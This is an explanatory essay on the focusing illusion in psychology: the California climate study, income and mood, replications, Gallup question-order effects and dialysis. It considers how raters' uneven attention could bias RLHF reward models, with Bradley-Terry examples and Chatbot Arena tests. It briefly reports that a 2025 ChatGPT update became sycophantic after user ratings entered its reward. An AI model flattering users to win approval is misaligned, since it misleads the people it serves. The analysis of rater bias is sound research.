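# The focusing illusion and salient features in the human ratings used to train AI

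## The focusing illusion and how it was first shown

The focusing illusion is an error that people make when they judge a whole while attending to one part of it. They tend to give that part more weight than it has in experience, or than they would give it after considering everything relevant. The management researcher David Schkade and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman named the effect in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998). For example, a car buyer who is thinking about leather seats will feel that they matter a good deal to what owning the car will be like, but a few months later will drive to work thinking about the traffic. Kahneman (2011) used the seats as his example in *Focusing Illusion*, a short essay for general readers. He expected the illusion to be weaker for books on tape, because they keep attracting attention. The seats are an attribute of the car, meaning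 one aspect of the thing judged. They are also a salient feature, which is an attribute that draws attention because it is easy to see or because it differs between the options.

Overall judgments of this kind help to shape AI systems. Chatbots such as ChatGPT learn part of their behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual steps. Developers start with a language model that can already answer questions and ask people, called raters, to compare responses to the same prompt and say which is better. They use these judgments to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score, and then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. RLHF is now one of several training stages, and for tasks such as mathematics developers can reward answers that a program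 can check. Where no such check exists, they rely on raters' overall impressions. If raters give too much weight to one attribute, the reward model can learn to do the same, and training can spread that bias to every conversation. Lambert's *Preference Data* warns that biases in raters' choices pass easily to the final model. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes a related case from April 2025, when the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward for a ChatGPT update. Its early assessment was that this change, combined with others, may have helped to make the model sycophantic, or too ready to please. None of this involved a test for the focusing illusion. Its relevance to RLHF is inferred from the similarity between a rater's task and the tasks that psychologists have studied.

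### The proposed mechanism

In 1978, Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman reported that paraplegics and lottery winners differed only slightly from other people in life satisfaction. Most outsiders would guess that the differences were larger. Schkade and Kahneman began with this puzzle and explained the gap between guess and report by two processes, one in the person living the life and one in the person judging it.

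People adapt to changes in their lives, probably in part because their attention shifts. A new paraplegic thinks about the disability constantly, but after the novelty wears off, much of the day goes to meals, gossip and other things that have little to do with it. Someone judging a paraplegic's life by imagining it thinks of the disability from the start, because it sets this life apart, and doesn't think of the meals and the gossip. The judge may be right about how bad the disability feels to a person who is thinking about it, but wrongly assumes that the person thinks about it most of the time. People can make the same mistake about their own lives, as when they wonder how a move or a divorce would turn out.

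Schkade and Kahneman extended the idea beyond happiness. They argued that people find it difficult or impossible to give proper weight to what is in the foreground of attention and what is in the background at the same time. They cited older experiments in which people estimated why a car might fail to start and gave more probability to causes listed by name than to causes grouped under "other". This broader version could apply to raters of AI responses. Raters don't live with a response and adapt to it, so the first process has no close counterpart in rating, but narrow attention at the moment of judgment may well have one.

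As preliminary evidence, Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students how paraplegics behave and feel, and whether they had ever known one. Students who had never known a paraplegic estimated that paraplegics are in a bad mood 43% of the time and a good mood 32% of the time. Students with a paraplegic friend or relative estimated 20% and 53%. This fits the theory, since people who know a paraplegic are more likely to think about the rest of that person's life. But it would also fit if the other students simply knew little about paraplegics, and the researchers did not compare either group's answers with reports from paraplegics themselves. They also cited a survey in which people expected future changes to affect their well-being far more than they thought similar past changes had, and an experiment in which students' reported happiness was much more strongly correlated with their dating lives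 when they had first been asked about dates.

### The California study

Schkade and Kahneman began the main study because they wanted to know how accurately people can predict the effect of a changed climate on the well-being of future generations. Such predictions may influence how urgent global warming seems. The researchers compared California and the Midwest because the two regions already differed in climate.

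Survey firms recruited 1,993 undergraduates at Michigan and Ohio State in the Midwest and at the Los Angeles and Irvine campuses of the University of California. The researchers randomly assigned some students to rate their own lives and others to rate the life of a student "with your values and interests" at one of the other universities, in either the same region or the other one. All of them rated satisfaction with life overall and with 11 attributes, such as job prospects, safety and winter weather, on a scale from −5 (extremely dissatisfied) to +5 (extremely satisfied). They then rated how important each attribute was to the person's well-being, on a scale from 1 to 5.

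The table shows how many points higher California scored than the Midwest on the satisfaction scale, for life overall and for seven of the attributes. A negative number means the Midwest scored higher.

| Rating | Students' own lives | Predicted by Midwesterners | Predicted by Californians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Winter weather | 4.03 | 4.42 | 3.07 |
| Overall climate | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.45 |
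| Natural beauty | 0.88 | 1.87 | −0.48 |
| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |
| Social life | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Job prospects | −0.13 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Personal safety | 0.55 | −0.93 | −0.69 |

Students in the two regions were about equally satisfied with their lives, but judges in both regions expected Californians to be more satisfied, by a modest margin of roughly three-tenths of a standard deviation. These figures are corrected for demographic differences, which matters because the samples differed greatly. In the Midwest, 78% of the students were white, compared with 25% in California, and Asian American students, who were far more numerous in California, reported lower satisfaction. Even without the correction, white students in the two regions were about equally satisfied, averaging 2.95 in the Midwest and 2.98 in California.

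Midwestern students were much less satisfied with their winters, and the judges predicted the size of that difference fairly well. But they wrongly expected the difference to carry over into satisfaction with life as a whole. Schkade and Kahneman argued that students assessing their own lives thought about more central matters and hardly considered climate.

The researchers ran two further analyses to test whether attention to regional differences was responsible. The first compared importance ratings. Students who judged someone in the other region gave the climate-related attributes an average importance of 3.28, against 3.06 from students who judged someone in their own region. The difference is small, but it appeared for each of the five climate-related attributes, and a similar one appeared for cultural opportunities. The researchers assigned students a region at random, so the comparison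 is good evidence that thinking about a distant place makes its distinctive features seem more important. Even so, when asked directly, students on the whole did not consider climate very important, and ranked it below jobs, studies, money, safety and social life.

The other test was a mediation analysis, which checks whether one variable can account for the link between two others. If judges expected Californians to be happier only because of the winters, then judges who gave the same score for winter weather should also have given about the same score for life overall, whichever region they had in mind. The researchers therefore checked whether region still made a difference to predicted life satisfaction after they added the ratings of one attribute to the calculation. The F statistic, which measured that difference, was 26.6 before they added any attribute. It fell to 0.2 with winter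 weather added, to 2.1 with overall climate and to 0.1 with cultural opportunities, all too small to distinguish from chance. It fell only to 9.9 with job prospects and to 5.9 with social life, and it rose to 40.8 with personal safety.

This supports the account but does not settle it. The same student supplied both ratings in one sitting, so a general liking for California could have raised the scores for both life overall and its attributes. Schkade and Kahneman acknowledged that this halo effect may have influenced some of the ratings. It cannot explain all of them, because judges in both regions rated California as less safe and Californians rated the Midwest as more beautiful. Schkade and Kahneman also considered that the judges might genuinely believe life is worse in the Midwest, and the table gives this explanation some support. Californian judges expected job prospects to be almost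 a full point better in California, but students' own ratings showed no such advantage. A judge who is mistaken about jobs will overrate life in California even if they weight every attribute properly. Some of the predicted gap may therefore come from wrong facts rather than wrong weights, and the study does not separate the two. Schkade and Kahneman read the error about culture as another focusing effect, because Los Angeles does have more to offer but students seldom make use of it.

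Schkade and Kahneman also tested whether mentioning climate was enough to produce the illusion, and this part of the experiment failed. They told half the participants that the survey concerned the effect of climate on well-being, and told the rest that it concerned the well-being of students across the country. The importance ratings were unaffected. Schkade and Kahneman concluded that people do not think of climate when they assess their lives, even after a mild prompt. That is a reasonable reading, but they arrived at it after seeing the result, and it leaves open how strong a prompt has to be. Having to imagine life in a different place did change the ratings. A rater who sees two AI responses side by side is in a situation more like that one than like being told a survey's topic, though the California data do not bear on raters directly.

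### Income and mood

Eight years later, Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2006) applied the idea to money and other life circumstances in *Would You Be Happier If You Were Richer?* They asked working women in Texas what percentage of the previous day they had spent in a bad mood. They also asked for estimates of how much time people in contrasting circumstances typically spend in a bad mood, and compared these estimates with the reports of women actually in those circumstances. The gaps below are in percentage points, with the less fortunate group first.

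| Groups compared | Actual gap in bad mood | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Household income below $20,000 and above $100,000 | 12.2 | 32.0 |
| Women over 40, alone and married | −1.7 | 13.2 |
| Close supervision at work and no close supervision | 17.4 | 42.1 |
| No health insurance and excellent benefits | 4.5 | 30.5 |

Respondents exaggerated every gap. For income, most of the error was in their predictions about the poor. They predicted that women in low-income households spent 57.7% of their time in a bad mood, when the actual figure was 32.0%. For high-income households they predicted 25.7%, against an actual 19.8%. The actual figures came from small groups of 64 low-income and 59 high-income women. A more serious limit is that the researchers did not vary what respondents attended to. A focusing illusion would produce this exaggeration, but so would a false stereotype of poor people's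 lives.

Kahneman and colleagues also claimed more broadly that income has little to do with how people feel from moment to moment. Among 745 women in Columbus, Ohio, household income correlated at 0.32 with life satisfaction but at only 0.06 with happiness averaged over the episodes of the previous day. In the abstract of the published version of *Would You Be Happier If You Were Richer?*, they called the belief that high income goes with good mood "widespread but mostly illusory".

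Later work revised this account. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that emotional well-being rises with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levels off. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had prompted people on their phones to report how they felt, found no levelling off. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data, more than 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) concluded that average happiness keeps rising well past $100,000, by about the same amount with each doubling of income. They found a plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20%. The 2010 survey missed the continued rise because its yes-or-no questions could distinguish degrees of unhappiness but not degrees of happiness.

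Even the plateau that remained is in doubt. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, pointed out that the three researchers had taken the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study rather than estimating it from the new data. When he estimated the shape of the curve from the data, a straight line fit about as well as a bend. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, objected that the analysis compares different people at different incomes and adjusts for nothing else, so it cannot show how more money would affect anyone.

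The claim that higher income stops being associated with better moods above a middling level no longer holds for people in general, but the claim that the association is weak has held up better. Killingsworth and colleagues put the correlation at 0.09, and the typical person with a household income of $250,000 scored only about five points higher on a 100-point scale than the typical person with $15,000. They did not ask anyone to predict these differences, so their paper does not test the finding that people exaggerate them. Rohrer and Wenz's objection has limited force against that finding, because the Texas respondents predicted how groups of people feel, and such predictions should be compared with actual differences between groups. It would be a stronger objection to advice about whether to pursue a higher salary.

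### The need for a benchmark

Schkade and Kahneman ended the 1998 paper with the maxim "Nothing that you focus on will make as much difference as you think." A different version is better known. The 2006 paper credits them with the remark that a thing always seems more important than it is while a person is thinking about it, and Kahneman put a nearly identical sentence at the top of his 2011 essay. The original is more useful, because the difference that something makes can be measured and compared with what people expected, whereas importance is harder to measure. Schkade and Kahneman qualified the maxim in a footnote, allowing that the problem is less severe when people focus on things that really are important. By the same reasoning, a rater who concentrates on whether a medical answer is correct should do little harm.

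Giving an attribute heavy weight is therefore not in itself an illusion. Someone who dreads dark winters may be right to choose where to live by the weather. To show that a judgment is mistaken, a researcher needs a benchmark, an independent measure of how much the attribute matters. The California study used the life satisfaction of students in each region, and the income study used the mood that women reported for the previous day.

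The choice of benchmark is debatable. Midwestern students disliked their winters but reported being as satisfied with their lives as the Californians were. Schkade and Kahneman concluded that the judges had overrated the climate's effect, but the residents may have underrated it because a general question about life made them think about grades and friends rather than the cold. Kahneman and colleagues gave some support to this possibility when they wrote that people construct answers to such questions only when asked, and that the answers change with attention. The objection applies less to reports of mood, though the women in Texas were still summarizing a whole day from memory.

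The difficulty is greater with AI responses, because a rater's choice comes with no record of how the response turned out for its user. Raters may favour a neatly formatted answer because the formatting drew their attention or because it made the answer easier to use. To tell which, a researcher would need more than the choice, such as the rater's verdict after checking the whole response or evidence of how well the answer served its user.

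## Which focusing effects have been replicated

Psychologists who study overall judgments have directed people's attention mainly by asking about one part of life just before asking about the whole, by changing what they compare something with, and by asking them to imagine living in other circumstances, as Schkade and Kahneman did with California. The results have held up to very different degrees in later tests, and those of the best-known question-order experiments have held up worst.

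Much of the evidence comes from *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), which repeated 28 published findings with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. The researchers fixed their methods in advance and had other scientists review the plans. About half of the samples took part in each test, so a typical test had some 7,000 participants, while many of the original studies had fewer than 200. Fifteen of the findings showed a statistically significant effect in the original direction, usually a smaller one. The researchers did not choose the 28 to be representative of psychology, so the results for particular experiments matter more here than the overall replication rate.

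### Earlier questions about life

Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988), in *Priming and communication*, asked undergraduates how happy they were with their lives and about their dating. The two answers were uncorrelated when the general question came first, but had a correlation of 0.66 when the dating question came first. The researchers argued that the dating question brought dating to mind, and students then used it to judge their lives. This question-order effect disappeared when the two questions were presented as parts of one conversation. People in conversation try not to repeat themselves, so a student who has just described their dating may take the next question to be about everything else.

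Three years later Schwarz, Strack and Mai ran a similar experiment with 100 people, asking how satisfied they were with their relationship and with their "life-as-a-whole". The correlation between the two answers was 0.32 when the general question came first and 0.67 when the relationship question came first. Klein and colleagues repeated this version with 7,460 people and found a slight difference in the opposite direction.

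Most people in Many Labs 2 had already worked through other tasks, which might have obscured the effect, whereas participants in the original study had answered nothing beforehand. Klein and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 470 people who did this task first. The correlation was 0.41 in both orders. A group of that size is too small to rule out a modest effect, since the margin of error would still allow a rise from 0.41 to about 0.55, but it is large enough to rule out a difference as large as the original one.

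Small studies have continued to find the effect. In *Would You Be Happier If You Looked Better?*, Kaczmarek, Enko and colleagues (2014) gave 97 Polish students questionnaires about satisfaction with their bodies and with their lives, in random order. The two scores correlated much more strongly when the body questionnaire came first, although the difference between the orders was only just statistically significant.

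| Experiment | Participants | Correlation, life first | Correlation, specific topic first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz, Strack and Mai, relationships | 100 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Klein and colleagues, relationships | 7,460 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| The same, only people who did this task first | 470 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Kaczmarek and colleagues, body | 97 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Publication bias would produce large effects in small studies and none in a big one. If journals mostly publish small studies that find an effect, the published effects will be too large. Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi combined the available question-order experiments in a 2005 meta-analysis, and Schimmack returned to their data in *Thinking Too Fast About Life-Satisfaction Judgments*, a later post on his blog, Replication Index. He plotted each study's effect against its sampling error, which is greater in smaller studies, and found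 that the effects grew with the error. He then extended the trend line to an imaginary study with no sampling error, where the estimated effect was close to zero. Three results from Strack and Schwarz lay well above the line. The correction is rough, because small studies can differ from large ones in method as well as by chance, and Schimmack writes as a critic of this research. But his result agrees with the replication, which used none of the same data.

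Klein and colleagues did not rerun the dating experiment, so its result has not been directly refuted. But it is still poor evidence for a general rule that asking about one part of life makes that part dominate the judgment of the whole. A correlation of about 0.4 whichever question came first suggests that people consider their relationships whether or not someone has just mentioned them. The review *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* is compatible with this explanation. It allows that earlier questions may influence such judgments, but notes that people can also draw on more stable information.

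### Political questions in the Gallup poll

A much larger experiment did find an effect of earlier questions. From January 2008 the polling company Gallup telephoned 1,000 Americans a day and asked them to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. Because it was an election year, the interviewers began with politics. The ladder scores then moved in ways that no event could explain, so Gallup tested whether its questionnaire was responsible. From 6 January 2009 it asked a random half of respondents no political questions and started with the ladder.

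The half who were asked about politics first placed their lives about 0.6 of a rung lower. Deaton, in *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans*, found that this gap was about as large as the whole fall in the ladder during 2008, the year Lehman Brothers collapsed. It was only a little smaller than the effect of losing a job, so three-quarters of the population would have had to become unemployed to lower the average as much. On the day of President Obama's inauguration, neither half was asked about politics, and the gap shrank to 0.15.

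About 16 questions after the ladder question, respondents who were asked about politics first were still 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living. They were slightly more likely to report stress and anger on the previous day, but no less likely to report happiness or enjoyment.

On 6 April 2009 Gallup added a transition question after the political ones: "Are you satisfied or dissatisfied with your personal life today?" The gap fell from 0.6 of a rung to less than 0.1. The World Happiness Report (2013) put the reduction at over 80% and recommended that other survey designers use such questions and place neutral factual questions before any about well-being. In August Gallup also dropped a question about how things were going in the United States, after which Deaton could no longer distinguish the two halves. Gallup later revised its average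 ladder score for 2008 from 6.5 to 6.8 to remove the estimated effect of the political questions.

The effect varied between groups. Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, found that the question about the country's direction lowered life evaluations only among people who disapproved of it. African Americans rated their lives higher after a question about Obama's performance. The political questions also made the elderly appear better off relative to younger people. Someone using the poll to compare how well groups were doing could therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion, even if the national average had been right.

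Deaton and Stone described the effects as "not easily removed", though Gallup's experience with the transition question was more encouraging. Later tests support Deaton and Stone. Stone, Walentynowicz and colleagues (2022) asked 4,500 online workers about the political atmosphere and then about their lives, and tried three remedies that added either buffer questions or text to redirect attention. The political question again lowered life evaluations, and one remedy reduced the effect. In a second study, with a nationally representative sample of 906, they found the effect again but could not replicate the remedy's benefit.

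### Why politics mattered and relationships did not

Gallup's experiments tested for a change in the average score, while the relationship experiments tested for a change in a correlation. A reminder of politics was unpleasant for most Americans at the time (only a quarter approved of Congress), so it could lower the average. A reminder of one's relationship is pleasant for some people and painful for others, so it need not change the average. This explains why the results took different forms, but not why the correlation did not rise in Many Labs 2.

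A better explanation is that people already think about their relationships when they judge their lives, so asking about them adds little. They don't normally think about the state of the country, so asking about it brings in something new. This would also fit the Polish result, since body satisfaction had little connection with life satisfaction until the students had answered questions about it. It doesn't fit the California study, where telling students that a survey concerned climate had no effect, even though people seldom consider climate when judging their lives.

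Perhaps a passing mention is too weak, and people have to form an opinion about the topic before it affects the next answer. Two other results from Klein and colleagues fit this explanation. People who had unscrambled sentences containing words about heat were no more concerned about global warming than people who had unscrambled sentences about cold. People also did not predict a noticeably larger share of sales in their region for a phone called the P97 than for one called the P17. Neither task asked people to evaluate what was supposed to influence them. However, Kaczmarek and colleagues describe an earlier survey of people with Parkinson's disease in which the introduction alone seems to have been enough, though a disease the patient has is a stronger cue than a mention of climate is to a student. Health and life satisfaction were highly correlated among patients who had heard that the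 survey was about Parkinson's. Patients who thought it was a general survey showed the same high correlation only if the health questions came first.

Conversational habits may matter too. A person who has just rated their relationship may leave it out when rating "life-as-a-whole", which could cancel the effect of having it in mind or even produce the slight reversal in Many Labs 2. This would not happen with national politics, which was hardly part of the answer to begin with.

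It is also uncertain whether Gallup found a focusing illusion. Gallup thought that politics put people into a more negative frame of mind. If so, they may have judged every part of their lives more harshly without giving any one part too much weight. The small rise in reported stress and anger supports this reading. The transition question counts somewhat against it, since one question about personal life is more likely to redirect people's attention than to repair their mood. But that question also asks people to judge their lives, so some of the distortion may have moved into their answers to it. Because Gallup split respondents at random, the results do show that an irrelevant question can change an overall judgment by a large amount.

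### Contrast between options

People can also give an attribute too much weight because a comparison makes it easy to see. In 1998 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked 83 people to imagine a goodbye gift from a friend. Some imagined a $45 scarf from a shop where scarves cost between $5 and $50, and others a $55 coat from a shop where coats cost between $50 and $500. Those who imagined the scarf thought their friend was more generous, although the scarf cost less. Hsee called this the less-is-better effect.

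The less-is-better effect, in which people judge an expensive scarf to be a more generous gift than a cheap coat even though the coat costs more, replicated very well. Among 7,646 people, Klein and colleagues found average generosity ratings of 5.50 for the scarf and 4.61 for the coat on a scale from 0 to 6. The difference was 0.78 standard deviations, slightly more than the original 0.69, and it was significant in 89% of the individual samples.

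Each participant saw only one gift. Without a comparison, it is hard to judge how generous $45 or $55 is, but easy to see that the scarf is near the top of its price range and the coat near the bottom of its own. Someone shown both gifts could compare the prices directly. People may therefore give most weight to an item's standing within its category when they judge it alone, and more weight to the differences between items when they judge two side by side. The replication covered only separate judgments, so it supports the claim about items judged alone but did not test the claim about side-by-side comparisons. Rating the scarf as the more generous gift is not clearly a mistake, because buying the best scarf in the shop may express more generosity than buying one of the cheapest coats, and the study had no independent benchmark for generosity.

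A related effect was replicated, but it was weaker. Klein and colleagues asked people whether they would travel to another branch of a shop to save a fixed sum on one of two purchases. When the saving was on the cheaper item, 49% said they would go, compared with 32% when it was on the more expensive one, although the total bill was the same. The case for calling this judgment an error is clearer, because the saving and the journey were the same in both versions.

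Other wording effects failed to replicate. In 1993, the psychologist Eldar Shafir proposed that people look for good features when they choose an option and for bad features when they reject one. He had 170 people play jurors in a custody case between a parent who was average in every respect and one with both stronger advantages and stronger drawbacks. The more extreme parent was picked by 64% of those asked who should get custody and by 55% of those asked who should be denied it. If the two questions were equivalent, those figures would add up to 100%, but they came to 119%. With 7,901 participants, Klein and colleagues got 45.5% and 47.6%, a total of 93%, which is a small effect in the opposite direction.

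FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, a record of replication attempts, lists a second failure from 2021, in which 1,026 people answered Shafir's original problems and showed no consistent effect. *Choosing rejecting and closely replicating 30 years later* argues that people no longer see some features in the problems as good or bad in the way they did in 1993, and reports that updated versions reproduce Shafir's findings. That is a fair objection to the second replication, and it may also apply to the custody case. But an effect that depends on revising the descriptions is hard to predict for new material. *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility* offers another explanation, that people give more weight to the differences between options when they choose than when they reject. On that view, the direction of the effect depends on which option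 is more attractive overall.

Asking "which is worse?" instead of "which is better?" does not reliably change which features people notice. The order in which the options are named may not matter much either. Amos Tversky and Itamar Gati reported in 1978 that people found two countries more similar when the less prominent one came first, as in "Mexico and the United States", but Klein and colleagues found no such difference among 3,549 people. Whether people see one item or two seems to matter more, because the gift ratings depended strongly on the range around each gift.

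### Imagined changes of life

The California study is not among the 28 findings in Many Labs 2, and Kaczmarek and colleagues do not include a repeat of it in their list of earlier demonstrations of the illusion, so its main result still appears to rest on the original study. Research on other circumstances has found similar errors. In a 2009 study described by Kaczmarek and colleagues, Lara Aknin and others asked people to predict the life satisfaction of ten individuals with different incomes. The participants exaggerated how dissatisfied the poor were but were accurate about people with high incomes. This matches the earlier survey of women in Texas, where most of the error also concerned the poor.

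The most careful measurements come from kidney patients. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) studied 49 people who needed a machine to filter their blood for about three hours, three times a week, and matched each with a healthy person of similar age, education, sex and race. For a week, all 98 carried handheld computers that beeped at random moments, usually once every 90 minutes during the day, and prompted them to report how they had felt just before the beep. These reports didn't rely on memory or on a person's summary of their own life. The researchers also asked for several estimates of mood. The table gives the averages on a scale from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

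| Mood | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Reported through the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Estimated beforehand for a typical week | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Imagined for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined for a life without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy group's, and the small difference was not statistically significant. Healthy people expected to feel bad on average if they were on dialysis, but the patients felt good on average. The patients, in turn, mistakenly thought they would have been much happier without the disease. Their estimate of 1.16 was well above the mood that healthy people reported. This mistake is hard to attribute to a false stereotype, since the patients knew what their own days were like and had presumably once been healthy.

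Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, so the sample may have left out the most miserable. Riis and colleagues checked by giving a short questionnaire to patients who had declined, and their average was 0.74, almost the same as the participants'. Patients may also have lowered their standards, calling a mood "very pleasant" that a healthy person would have called "slightly pleasant". The researchers thought this unlikely, because related studies found the same disagreement with scales that leave less room for such shifts. *Misimagining the Unimaginable*, a review from the same year, however, concluded that patients do misreport their well-being, but that healthy people mispredict it too.

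There is therefore good evidence that healthy people exaggerate the misery of dialysis, at least when mood is the benchmark. It is less clear that narrow attention is the reason. Riis and colleagues attributed most of the error to a failure to foresee adaptation, and cited two earlier studies as evidence that the focusing illusion was the less plausible cause. The explanations overlap, because Schkade and Kahneman thought people adapt partly by ceasing to pay attention to their new circumstances, but they suggest different corrections. Reminding people of the meals, friends and television programmes that dialysis leaves untouched should help if narrow attention is to blame, while reminding them how they got used to earlier misfortunes should help more if they underestimate adaptation. *Disability and Sunshine* (Ubel, Jepson and Loewenstein, 2005) considered both as ways to improve predictions.

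People who rate AI responses have no adaptation to foresee. So if most of the error about dialysis came from failing to foresee adaptation, we can't use the size of that error to estimate how badly raters would weigh the features of a response.

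## How uneven attention changes the reward learned from comparisons

The psychological experiments do not show how strong a focusing illusion raters have, if they have one at all. But we can work out what such an illusion would do to a reward model, because developers usually turn comparisons into scores with one formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If response A has the score a and response B has the score b, the chance that a rater prefers A is

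P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training searches for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

The formula allows for mistakes, but assumes that they depend only on how far apart the two scores are and not, for example, on how easy it is to see why one response is better. The usual method also assumes that all raters share the same scores. Under these assumptions, an even split between two responses must mean that they are equally good.

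A side-by-side comparison may break these assumptions by drawing attention to visible differences, as climate drew the attention of students in the California study. Differences in length or headings stand out, while a difference in accuracy may take checking to find. But the students rated one target at a time and had to imagine it, whereas a rater can read both responses in full. Seeing them together could even help the rater notice errors, for example when the responses give contradictory figures.

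### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, two responses have scores out of 10 for accuracy and length, and raters value both qualities. A rater who considered everything would give accuracy a weight of 0.8 and length 0.2. Length is easier to see, so in a quick comparison the weight on accuracy falls to 0.4 and the weight on length rises to 0.6.

| Response | Accuracy | Length | Value with considered weights | Value with attention-shifted weights |
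|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 6.4 | 7.2 |

With considered weights, A leads by 0.8, and by the Bradley–Terry formula it wins 69% of comparisons. With attention-shifted weights, B leads by 1.6, and A wins only 17%. A reward model trained on those choices would score B higher, and a chatbot trained on that reward would learn to give longer and less accurate answers. Hiring more raters would not help, because their choices would only estimate the 17% more precisely. A smaller shift would also do harm, since B overtakes A as soon as the weight on accuracy falls below two-thirds.

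### Separating value from attention

In the example we know the considered weights, but a developer sees only the choices. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, examined what can be recovered from choices alone. The starting point is rational inattention, an idea from economics that people stop gathering information when more of it is not worth the effort. Xing's formula is

log odds = salience + attention × difference in deliberative reward

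The log odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's. In the Bradley–Terry model, they equal the difference between the two scores. Deliberative reward is the value a rater would assign after considering everything relevant. Attention multiplies the difference in deliberative reward, so when attention is zero, that difference has no effect on the choice. Salience is anything that pushes the rater towards one response regardless of value, such as its format or its position on the page. Xing derives the formula from the economic theory only under special conditions, and otherwise adopts it as a simplification.

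In the worked example the log odds for A are −1.6. At least three explanations fit that number exactly.

| Attention | Difference in deliberative reward | Salience | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −2.0 | −1.6 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −2.4 | −1.6 |
| 1 | −1.6 | 0 | −1.6 |

With attention at 0.5, raters take in half of A's real advantage, and B's length biases them toward B. With attention at 1 and salience at −2.4, they take in the whole advantage, but the bias is stronger. In the last row, raters judge without distortion and think B is the better answer. A developer would want to correct the raters in the first two cases and follow them in the third, but all three produce the same 17%.

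Xing proved that this ambiguity is general. For any values proposed for a set of responses, some combination of attention and salience will reproduce the observed choices. A larger reward model or more comparisons of the same kind therefore cannot determine which values are correct. Developers would need further assumptions or another kind of evidence.

A good fit does not show that the scores are right. If raters give every pair the same attention, and each response's length adds a fixed amount to its appeal, the Bradley–Terry model will fit the choices perfectly and count the appeal of length as part of the reward. A focusing illusion shared by most raters would probably take this form.

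### Close and hidden differences

Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from comparisons that are hard because the difference is hidden. Suppose two recipes differ by only 0.1 in deliberative reward, and raters give them full attention. The better one will win about 52% of the time. Now suppose one of two medical answers contains a serious error, making the difference 2, but the error is so hard to find that attention is only 0.05. The better answer will again win about 52% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry model will treat the two answers as nearly equal.

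If salience played no part, more comparisons would eventually show which medical answer is better, but halving attention quadruples the minimum number needed. By Xing's formula, finding the better answer with at most a 5% risk of error would take at least 324 comparisons of that one pair. If salience favoured the faulty answer even slightly, more comparisons would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

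Attention can also vary from pair to pair, and then the fitted ranking can be wrong even though most raters choose the better item in every pair. Xing shows this with three items whose deliberative rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The table gives the percentages for one version of this case, in which raters see each pair equally often and salience is zero.

| Pair | Difference in deliberative reward | Attention | Raters who choose the better item | Prediction of the fitted model |
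|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

If raters compare each pair of three answers, A, B and C, 100 times, they might prefer A to B 60 times, A to C 60 times and B to C 88 times. B beats C more often than A does because raters notice C's faults much more readily next to B. This could happen if C gave a wrong date, B gave the right one and A left the date out. A then has 120 wins and B has 128. When every pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry ranking follows total wins, and the fitted scores are about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. A reward model trained on these choices would rank B above A, although 60% of the raters who compared the two directly preferred A.

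### Tests on real choices

Uneven attention of this kind should produce comparisons that don't fit a single score for each item. If each item had one score, A's lead over B plus B's lead over C would equal A's lead over C. In the three-item case, the first two leads add up to 2.4 in log odds, but A's lead over C is only 0.4. Xing looked for such mismatches in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. Xing dropped ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 32 models.

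Even the best-fitting set of scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log odds unexplained. Chance alone would leave 2.5% unexplained on average, and would leave at least 4.2% less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008). The result was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). Overall, this is reasonable evidence that a single score per model doesn't quite fit these votes, though the misfit is small.

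This result is much weaker evidence about attention. The votes come from different people judging different prompts, so a model that is good at code but poor at poetry could produce the same mismatches even if every voter paid full attention. Xing acknowledges that pooling the votes could be responsible. The test would also miss a steady preference for longer answers, because a single score can account for it.

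In a second dataset, from an older perception experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the right answer and how large the difference was. The same difference in angle affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others'. People also tended to choose the bar they looked at longer. An extra second of looking at a bar was associated with about as large a change in the odds of choosing it as a full step in the actual difference, although people may also look longer at a bar because they are already leaning towards it.

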